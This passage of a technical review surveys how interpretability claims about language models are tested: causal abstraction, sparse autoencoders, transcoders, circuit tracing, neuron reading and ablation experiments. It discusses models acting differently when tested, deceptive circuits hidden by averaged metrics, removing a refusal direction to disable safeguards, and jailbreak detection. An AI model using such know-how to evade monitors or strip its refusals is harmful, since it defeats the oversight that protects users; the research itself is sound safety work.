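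The change may be smaller than it sounds, since a set that slips from 95.1% to 94.9% no longer counts even though the computation has hardly changed. Still, someone who identified the two heads at one checkpoint would have been wrong to report at a later one that two heads were enough. An interpretability claim therefore has to name the version of the model, and each round of training is a reason to repeat the main tests.

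A steel case behaves the same in a furnace as in an accidental fire of the same heat, but a language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. It processes the text of the test, and test prompts often differ from real ones, for example by describing an artificial situation. If training has made the model respond to such differences, the activations recorded in the test may come from a computation that does not run in ordinary use, so examining them does not remove the problem. To make a test resemble real use, researchers would have to match the cues the model responds to, and they may not know what those are. Comparing activations from tests and real use would help if the tasks were otherwise alike.

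### Disagreement over what to predict

Engineers validating a fire simulation know that they want a temperature in degrees, but interpretability papers use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for different quantities, as Joshi and colleagues point out. Three teams studying why a model refuses harmful requests might all claim to have found the refusal mechanism. One may have measured how well activations predict refusal, and another how much overwriting those activations changes the refusal rate. The third may want to know which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards. Good evidence about refusal rates does not answer the third team's question, because an intervention that works on average may fail on that prompt.

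Assessors can't validate a claim until researchers have specified which quantity it predicts, on which inputs and after which interventions. For a simulation, engineers specify some of this in Sandia's ranking table, but they start with a shared physical vocabulary. Interpretability researchers often choose the parts, the measure and the threshold for success themselves, sometimes after seeing the results.

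### Advantages over physical experiments

In other respects, interpretability researchers are much better placed than engineers. An engineer can attach only a limited number of sensors to a steel case, and each sensor has some measurement error, whereas anyone with a network's weights can record every activation almost exactly.

He and colleagues show how much complete access can matter. They studied networks of four units, using a measure of how far a network works as a whole rather than as separate parts, which has a maximum of 1.21 bits. When one unit went unrecorded, networks whose true values differed by as much as 1.13 bits could produce identical data, so more trials would not have helped to distinguish them. In a related network with two hidden units, setting one of them once distinguished cases that passive recording could not.

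Interventions on a network are also easier to repeat than fire tests, and they cost far less. A fire destroys the steel case, and the next case will differ slightly from it. A researcher can run a network on the same prompt thousands of times and change one head in each run. Joshi and colleagues still describe evidence from interventions as expensive, because people may have to judge whether each answer is honest or harmful.

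Engineers also often can't test the complete system they simulate, but an interpretability researcher can always compare an explanation with the network it describes, on as many prompts as time allows.

These advantages make it easier to test an explanation, but many different explanations may pass the same tests.

### Many explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could single out its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

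Several algorithms can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then returns 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, then returns 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always return the same output, but their intermediate results differ.

The team searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, it listed every part of the network that could compute XOR on its own, and found 85 such circuits. It then looked for logical operations that fitted the activations of each circuit's units, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In the second, it started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could hold their intermediate results. A match counted as perfect if replacing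 the units' activations always had the same effect as replacing the intermediate result. The team found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Most of these explanations are incompatible because they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

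However, a network that computes XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so the tests can't rule out many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as they added operations, up to about four. Language models are much larger, which might increase the number, but they also do far more, which might reduce it. The team's only larger test used a network with layers of 128 units that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its final few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if it has any. It is therefore risky to assume that the problem disappears with size, but this result can't be used to estimate how many explanations would fit a language model.

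### Matching a network to an algorithm

The search that began with algorithms used a simple form of causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal variables to those of a simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes causal abstraction as a common language for the field, partly to guard against plausible explanations unrelated to a network's internal workings.

Suppose the prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm for completing it has one internal variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or second of the two names. Here it begins with the second, so the algorithm outputs "Juana". If researchers replace the variable's value with the value from a prompt whose second sentence begins with the first of its two names, the algorithm outputs "Kristi".

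The researchers then try the same exchange in the network. An alignment map converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which supposedly hold the algorithm's variable. They overwrite those coordinates with values from the other prompt, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. The exchange succeeds if the network also answers "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges that succeed.

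Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test means little if the alignment map can take any form. Under five assumptions, some map will match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the task:

- There are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
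- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under the second assumption, the activations still contain the whole input, so an unrestricted map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. The second and third assumptions may fail in some networks, although Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights.

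The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and researchers might never find it. The team therefore trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. They also did well on the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. So a perfect score does not show that a network runs the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

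In one experiment, however, the maps failed, with low accuracy on test prompts whose names had not appeared in the training prompts. Holding back some prompts at random would not have revealed this, because the same names would have appeared in both sets. Researchers who use flexible maps should therefore hold back whole categories of input.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't do much computing of their own because they can only rotate, stretch or otherwise mix the coordinates in fixed proportions. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's progress. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts its maps further, to linear ones that cannot lengthen any list of activations.

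Restricting the maps to linear ones needs its own justification, because a linear map may miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear maps after seeing their results, but admitted that they could not justify this formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps had partly learned the task.

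Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, they imagine a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a unit that registers whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing, so it can't affect the output. Suppose this unit's value is −2 for male and +2 for female, and the value along a direction the model does use is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The two values are then (−2, −1) for a sentence about a man and (+2, −1) for one about a woman.

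A linear map can treat the diagonal between these two directions as a single feature. Copying the woman's position along the diagonal into the man's sentence adds 2 to both readings, which gives (0, +1). The second reading now means plural, and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The model never uses the subject's gender to choose the verb, although the experiment seems to show that it does.

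The team found such false features in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The team could not say precisely when two directions in a network count as independent, so there is no routine test for a false feature yet. But the results mean that a high score with a linear map does not by itself show that a model uses the feature.

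*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under intervention without showing where the network represents each variable. A stricter version of causal abstraction assigns each variable its own block of units, with no overlap, which gives other researchers a more specific claim to test.

### What a finite experiment can certify

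He and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked which claims a limited number of experiments can establish. They compare the true mechanism with every mechanism that would make the claim false. The information distance, D*, is the average evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, under the best choice of experiments. If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to certify it eventually needs on average at least

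ln(1/α) / D*

trials, where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. For a risk of 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so if each trial gives 0.01 units of evidence, certification takes at least 300 trials on average.

They applied this to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, on three tasks: the two-name task, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. A typical claim was that some set of at most two attention heads was sufficient at a stated success rate. Before testing each claim, they registered it and predicted how many interventions the test would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and 89% of the intervention counts fell within the predicted range. All the certified sets also passed on a separate sample of prompts.

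The amount of testing a claim requires depends heavily on how it is worded. Researchers need only one example to show that some small set of heads is sufficient, but they have to rule out every smaller set to show that none of those would be. Testing all the heads in a model individually took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. A claim that a model contains no deceptive circuit also requires ruling out every candidate, and those candidates would be far harder to list than pairs of heads.

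The team also tested a safety claim in five models that usually refuse harmful requests. It certified with 120 to 200 interventions that removing a single direction from the activations stops refusal for more than 90% of such requests. On a further 572 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. This establishes that refusal depends on the direction, but not how the model decides that a request is harmful.

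These guarantees require the test prompts to be independent draws from a stated population, and the certificate covers only that population. They also depend on what the researchers count as success. In the tests with names, the researchers changed heads only at the last token, so they would miss heads that act earlier in the sentence. Having the weights makes the tests easier to run, but nobody can run every possible prompt, so researchers must still rely on samples.

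Within those limits, the results are more encouraging than those from the XOR network. For the task with names, He and colleagues used existing language models, GPT-2 small and five others of the same design that differed only in their random seeds. With the threshold at 90%, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient in each of those five, while GPT-2 small needed three. A strict enough criterion can therefore leave a single answer to where a model carries some information. It does not settle which algorithm the heads carry out, and a different threshold may give a different set of heads.

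### Whether prediction is enough

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and mention an earlier dispute over an alignment method in which the method's defenders argued that its explanations were useful because they let people predict and control the network. Similarly, two standard formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but always give the same predictions, so an engineer can use either to design a bridge.

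This reply holds when the rival explanations agree on everything that matters for the decision. If a developer only wants to know how a model will respond to prompts like those already tested, any explanation that predicts the responses is good enough. Monitoring refusal through one direction can likewise be useful even if nobody knows what computation produces the refusal.

The reply is weaker when the rival explanations disagree. Suppose a developer finds a circuit that produces a dangerous behaviour and disables it. If another circuit can produce the same behaviour, the model may still be dangerous, even though the explanation passed every test before the change. Explanations that agree on every tested prompt may also make different predictions about untested inputs, and a release decision often depends on those inputs.

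Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Researchers could report which rival explanations they have ruled out and which experiment would distinguish the rest. A developer could then check whether the remaining explanations would lead to different decisions, and pay for the extra experiment only if they would.

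## Measurements of how well an explanation reproduces behaviour

The most common check on a sparse autoencoder or a replacement model is to put it into the network and see what changes. If the network still predicts the same words, the features have probably kept most of what it needs. Researchers score this in several ways, and the same explanation can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

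### Putting the reconstruction into the network

Suppose researchers have trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after layer six of a small language model. They run the model on a new text and record its activations after layer six and its next-token probabilities. The autoencoder approximates each list of activations as a sum of features, called the reconstruction. The researchers then run the model on the same text again, replacing the activations after layer six with the reconstructions, so that every later layer uses them instead of the originals. Finally, they compare the next-token probabilities from the two runs.

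Researchers can test a transcoder by replacing an MLP's output with the transcoder's output. They can also replace every MLP at once, which is a much harder test because each layer receives input that earlier replacements have distorted.

One measure ignores the predictions and compares only the activations:

unexplained variance = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² / average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the real list of numbers, ŷ is the reconstruction and ȳ is the average list. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one no better than always using the average scores 1. The measure counts all errors of the same size equally, whether or not later layers use the wrong part.

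Two other measures compare the outputs. Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts on which both versions of the model give the highest probability to the same token. KL divergence compares the whole list of probabilities:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the original probability of a token and q is its probability after the replacement. Suppose the original model gives "Mary" 99% and "John" 1%, and the replacement gives them 51% and 49%. The two versions agree on the top token, but the KL divergence is 0.62, which is large. If the original gives 51% and 49% and the replacement gives 49% and 51%, they disagree on the top token, although the divergence is below 0.001.

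### How the baseline changes the score

Many papers report the loss recovered. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next), so lower is better. The recovered share is

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with reconstruction) / (baseline loss − original loss)

where the baseline is the loss after researchers remove the layer's activations altogether. Take an invented model with a loss of 2.0. With the reconstruction in place the loss is 2.3, and with the layer removed it is 8.0. The recovered share is (8.0 − 2.3) / (8.0 − 2.0) = 0.95, which sounds close to perfect.

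Much of that score comes from the 8.0. Setting a layer's activations to zero gives later layers something they never met in training, and the predictions collapse. A gentler baseline, such as overwriting the activations with their average, does less damage and lowers the score of the very same reconstruction:

| Baseline loss | Loss with reconstruction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2.3 | 0.95 |
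| 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.70 |

The loss rises by 0.3 in every row, which can mean a large drop in ability. If tripling the training compute of models like this one lowers their loss by 0.1, a rise of 0.3 undoes three triplings, and the model predicts text about as well as one trained with 1/27 of the compute.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this kind of estimate for the best sparse autoencoders of the time. Inserting one at a single layer usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the original compute. In the replies, Leo Gao agreed that loss recovered is misleadingly high when the baseline is zero. Neel Nanda also thought this seemed true but warned that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find, so the compute estimate is rough. Reporting the rise in loss itself avoids both problems,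 as long as readers know how much a rise of that size matters.

Scores for circuits have the same structure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define a circuit's faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the answer for a contrasting prompt, and "nothing" means that every component has been ablated. A circuit can score above 1 if the components left out of it were working against the right answer. It then performs the task better than the model does, which makes it a worse description of the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two results, one that rewards good performance and one that penalises any departure from 1.

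### Anthropic's circuit tracing

In the best-known attempt to replace all of a model's MLPs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly released model. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

The largest replacement for the research model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. It predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts were harder than ordinary text because the team kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. A replacement for Haiku with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

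A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. It keeps the attention weights from the original run and adds whatever the features missed on that prompt to each MLP's reconstruction. Its output then matches the original's exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are good, because the corrections would produce the match however bad the features were.

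It matters how much the corrections contribute to the answer. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an answer on one prompt, show the corrections as "error nodes". These have no label and no traced cause. Two scores measure their influence. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt through features.

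The replacement score is lower than completeness because gaps compound along a path. If every step gets 80% of its input from known sources, a path of two steps is 64% explained. In one graph that the team presents as representative, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness on that prompt, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

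These graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while a more cautious setting kept 236 nodes and gave 0.87. The diagrams in the paper are smaller still. The team did not score them because they leave out necessary but dull parts, so the measurements don't apply to the explanation a reader sees.

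Fixing the attention weights also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the token after a correct option. It did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because that step happened in the attention.

In a companion study of Haiku, the team judged that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published cases come mostly from that quarter, but a developer who wants to explain a particular worrying answer can't choose an easier prompt.

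### Replacement models in 2026

Later replacement models have not closed the gap. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, an open 36-layer model. Their best version left an average of 27% of the variance unexplained across layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the method move features to the layers that needed them lowered the share in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and raised it in the last nine layers.

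Some published scores are much higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training these transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time. The prompts in that paper came from a narrow set of memory tasks, 50 for each stage of the task, while Anthropic's came from varied text and excluded easy cases. Both the 98.7% and Anthropic's 50% are hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

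Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that reconstructing activations more accurately does not always bring predictions closer to the original model's. They built an alternative to transcoders for Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons in its MLPs and setting the rest to zero. This worked badly on its own, with an unexplained variance above 1. After they trained a single linear map to correct the output, its token predictions were closer to the original model's than those of transcoders, even though it still reconstructed the activations much less accurately. Further additions improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

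Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that transcoders use some of their features to represent structure that does not affect what the model does. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the linear map for the neurons partly to match the output, whereas transcoders usually learn only to match activations. Still, the comparison shows that unexplained variance and agreement of outputs can rank two explanations in opposite orders, so an assessor needs both measures.

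### Good reconstruction and useful features

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. *SAEBench*, a 2025 benchmark that scores more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures, found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better practical performance. One design reconstructed activations slightly less well than its rivals but was much better at keeping different concepts in different features.

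In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a safety task, detecting users' harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (instructions designed to get round a model's safeguards), and tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with other jailbreaks. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the new prompts because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

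Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did better on the new prompts. It scored 0.999, where 1 means that it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single feature was good enough even on the training data. Detectors that used about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

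Smith and colleagues do not treat one task as decisive, and point out that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. But other comparisons gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simple baselines on individual datasets but had no consistent advantage. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same researchers, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations for locating the variables a model uses in a task, and that a method that learned from labelled examples did best.

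In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply that these tests evaluate the method on the wrong task. In all of them, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, and a probe trained on labelled examples of that concept is hard to beat. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they can find concepts that nobody has thought of and therefore nobody could train a probe for.

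In Smith and colleagues' project, for example, one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, and the team might not have noticed this flaw if it had used only probes. The team corrected the data before making the comparison, so the probe's excellent score is partly due to the autoencoder. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports finding similar flaws with simpler tools.

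The reply is convincing for claims that serve as leads, since a feature that reveals an unexpected concept is useful even if the dictionary misses many others. But finding unknown concepts with an autoencoder doesn't show that none remain, so it can't establish a claim of absence.

### Reading the neurons directly

All these methods train a second network and must then account for its errors. In late 2026 several groups argued that the second network is often unnecessary, because the neurons inside the MLPs can be interpreted directly. For each token, a neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed list of weights by it, and adds the result to the layer's output. Researchers had given up on neurons because many of them respond to several apparently unrelated things.

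In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most of these responses look related when studied with better tools. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

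In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on seemingly unrelated texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the Gospel of John, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

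Earlier in 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues had traced circuits through neurons and found that these needed no more units than circuits traced with sparse autoencoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations. The features that matched no neuron tended to differ between training runs.

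Keeping every neuron eliminates the reconstruction error, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output. But a large model has too many active neurons for anyone to read. Researchers must ignore the weak ones and describe the rest in words, and each step introduces its own error.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that is a rise of about 0.06. At the rate assumed in the invented example, this is like losing nearly half of the training compute.

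Written descriptions of the neurons let another model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the test only required telling passages where it fired from random text, which is easy. In a harder test, a model simulated a neuron's activations from its description alone. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, and only where the neuron was strongly active.

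The number of neurons kept is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. According to the reply, Tigges and colleagues also left one always-active expert untouched, and counting it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

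Neurons also detect some specific concepts poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and the transcoder feature they selected for a phrase responded to it in about 76% of cases. For neurons the figure was close to zero, although classifiers built on the neurons had scored 0.988 out of 1. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

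Reading neurons therefore removes one source of error, the second network's failure to copy the first, and makes it easier to see what has been left out. But a developer still can't tell whether the weak activations can be ignored or whether the descriptions are right. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted substantially over the past year, from decomposing models completely towards research that could help with safety now or within 18 months.

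### Different mechanisms and rare failures

A replacement model can reproduce the original model's outputs and still work differently. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Anthropic's per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activated one another. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does build up the answer in steps, the shorter account misdescribes it. They add that even a transcoder with no error on its training texts might have learned a different function, which would show up as large errors on other kinds of text. To find out whether the original takes the same steps, researchers have to change one step and see what follows.

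Averages also hide rare failures. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a deceptive answer, and a replacement model raises the loss on those tokens from 2 to 12 while leaving all others unchanged, the average loss rises by only 0.001. That increase would go unnoticed, even though the replacement no longer reproduces the behaviour that a safety team is looking for.

In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a language model and then applied the replacement model they had trained before the edit. Over 20 trials, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on prompts about other facts. Training the replacement model further on general text did not fix the drop. A developer who updates a model and rechecks the old explanation on ordinary text could miss the one place where it no longer holds.

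Smith and colleagues' results warrant similar caution. When they trained the probe for harmful intent on a standard autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts and jailbreaks.

Anthropic's method could not trace what led Haiku to refuse a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. A replacement model meant for safety work needs a separate score on prompts like this one.

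## Experiments that intervene inside the network

Researchers check an explanation against the original network by changing the network while it runs and recording the effect. Most of the evidence that a network uses a particular component comes from these experiments. The results depend heavily on what the researchers replace the component with, which is easy to overlook when a paper gives a single score.

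### How the interventions work

The simplest intervention is an ablation. Researchers run the network on a prompt, replace one component's activation with a reference value, let the later layers continue, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. Using the component's average activation over many prompts as the reference value does less damage than using zero, because it removes only what varies between those prompts, such as which name a head is copying, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that the next word is a name.

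In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another prompt. Suppose researchers suspect that a certain head carries the answer "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. They run the network on a corrupted version of the sentence, with three unrelated names, and save the head's activation. Then they run the original sentence, insert the saved activation, and measure how much the preference for "Mary" falls. They can also do the reverse and put the head's original activation into a run on the corrupted sentence. The usual score is then the share of the preference that returns:

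recovery = (score after patching − score on corrupted prompt) / (score on original prompt − score on corrupted prompt)

To test causal abstraction, researchers use interchange interventions, which also require them to predict the network's new answer. If certain units hold the sum of the first two numbers in 1 + 2 + 3, replacing their activations with those from a run on 4 + 5 + 6 should make the network answer 12 (9 + 3). Any other answer counts against the hypothesis, even if it shows that the units matter.

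Researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test a whole hypothesis at once. The experimenter writes down what information each component supposedly carries, then replaces its activation with one from a randomly chosen prompt that agrees on that information. If a head supposedly carries only the position of the repeated name, the replacement comes from a sentence with different names in the same positions. For components that supposedly don't matter, it can come from any prompt. The hypothesis passes the test if the network still performs the task. The full procedure treats every route through the network separately, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. This often makes the procedure impractical.

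### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A circuit is necessary for a task if the network does badly without it, and sufficient if it does well alone. It is specific if removing it leaves other abilities intact. Specificity has no standard formula, but a reasonable set of definitions is:

necessity = 1 − (score without the circuit / score of the whole network)

sufficiency = score of the circuit alone / score of the whole network

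specificity = 1 − (share of the score lost on other tasks / share lost on this task)

The first two assume that the network would score about zero with everything ablated. If it doesn't, researchers subtract the fully ablated network's score from each score, as Mueller and colleagues do when they measure faithfulness.

Here is an invented example, in which the score is the strength of a network's preference for the right name:

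| Experiment | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 4.0 | |
| Circuit removed | 0.6 | Necessity 0.85 |
| Circuit alone, average activations elsewhere | 3.4 | Sufficiency 0.85 |
| Circuit alone, activations from random inputs elsewhere | 1.8 | Sufficiency 0.45 |

Both sufficiency figures are correct. When the rest of the network is set to its average activations, it still supplies the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Activations from random inputs remove that information and add misleading signals about other words. A paper that reports only "sufficiency 0.85" omits the choice of replacement activations, which affects the figure.

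If removing the circuit also lowers the score on naming capital cities from 5.0 to 4.5, a loss of 10%, specificity is 1 − 0.10/0.85, or about 0.88.

Each figure needs a random control, because removing any set of that many components might destroy most of the network's ability. For necessity, researchers remove random sets of the same size from outside the circuit. For sufficiency, they keep random sets of the same size and ablate everything else. If those sets typically score 0.1, a sufficiency of 0.85 is impressive, but if they score 0.8, the circuit does barely better than a random set. For specificity, researchers measure how much removing random sets damages the other tasks. If performance on those tasks also drops by 10%, removing the circuit has no unusual side effects.

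### Modular addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120 and the correct answer is 7. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, and it answered nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

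According to the team, the network adds by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock. It turns each number a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the team calls the key frequencies. It combines the angles of the two numbers using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. Each possible answer c then receives a score that is roughly a weighted sum, over the five values of k, of

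cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each of these cosines equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one step short of a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

The team first looked for this pattern in the network's weights and activations. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, accounted for almost all of the matrix that converts the MLP's activations into scores. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. The team then intervened, and measured the loss on the pairs that the network had not seen in training:

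| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. With only those directions, it does slightly better than usual. The team also removed frequencies from the output one at a time. Removing any of the five clearly hurt performance, while removing any of the other 51, which served as the control, did not.

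Few interpretability claims have evidence this good. The task has so few inputs that Nanda and colleagues could test every pair left out of training, whereas researchers can only sample a language model's possible prompts. The claim is still about particular networks. The team found broadly consistent results in networks with other depths and primes, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

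### The name-picking circuit

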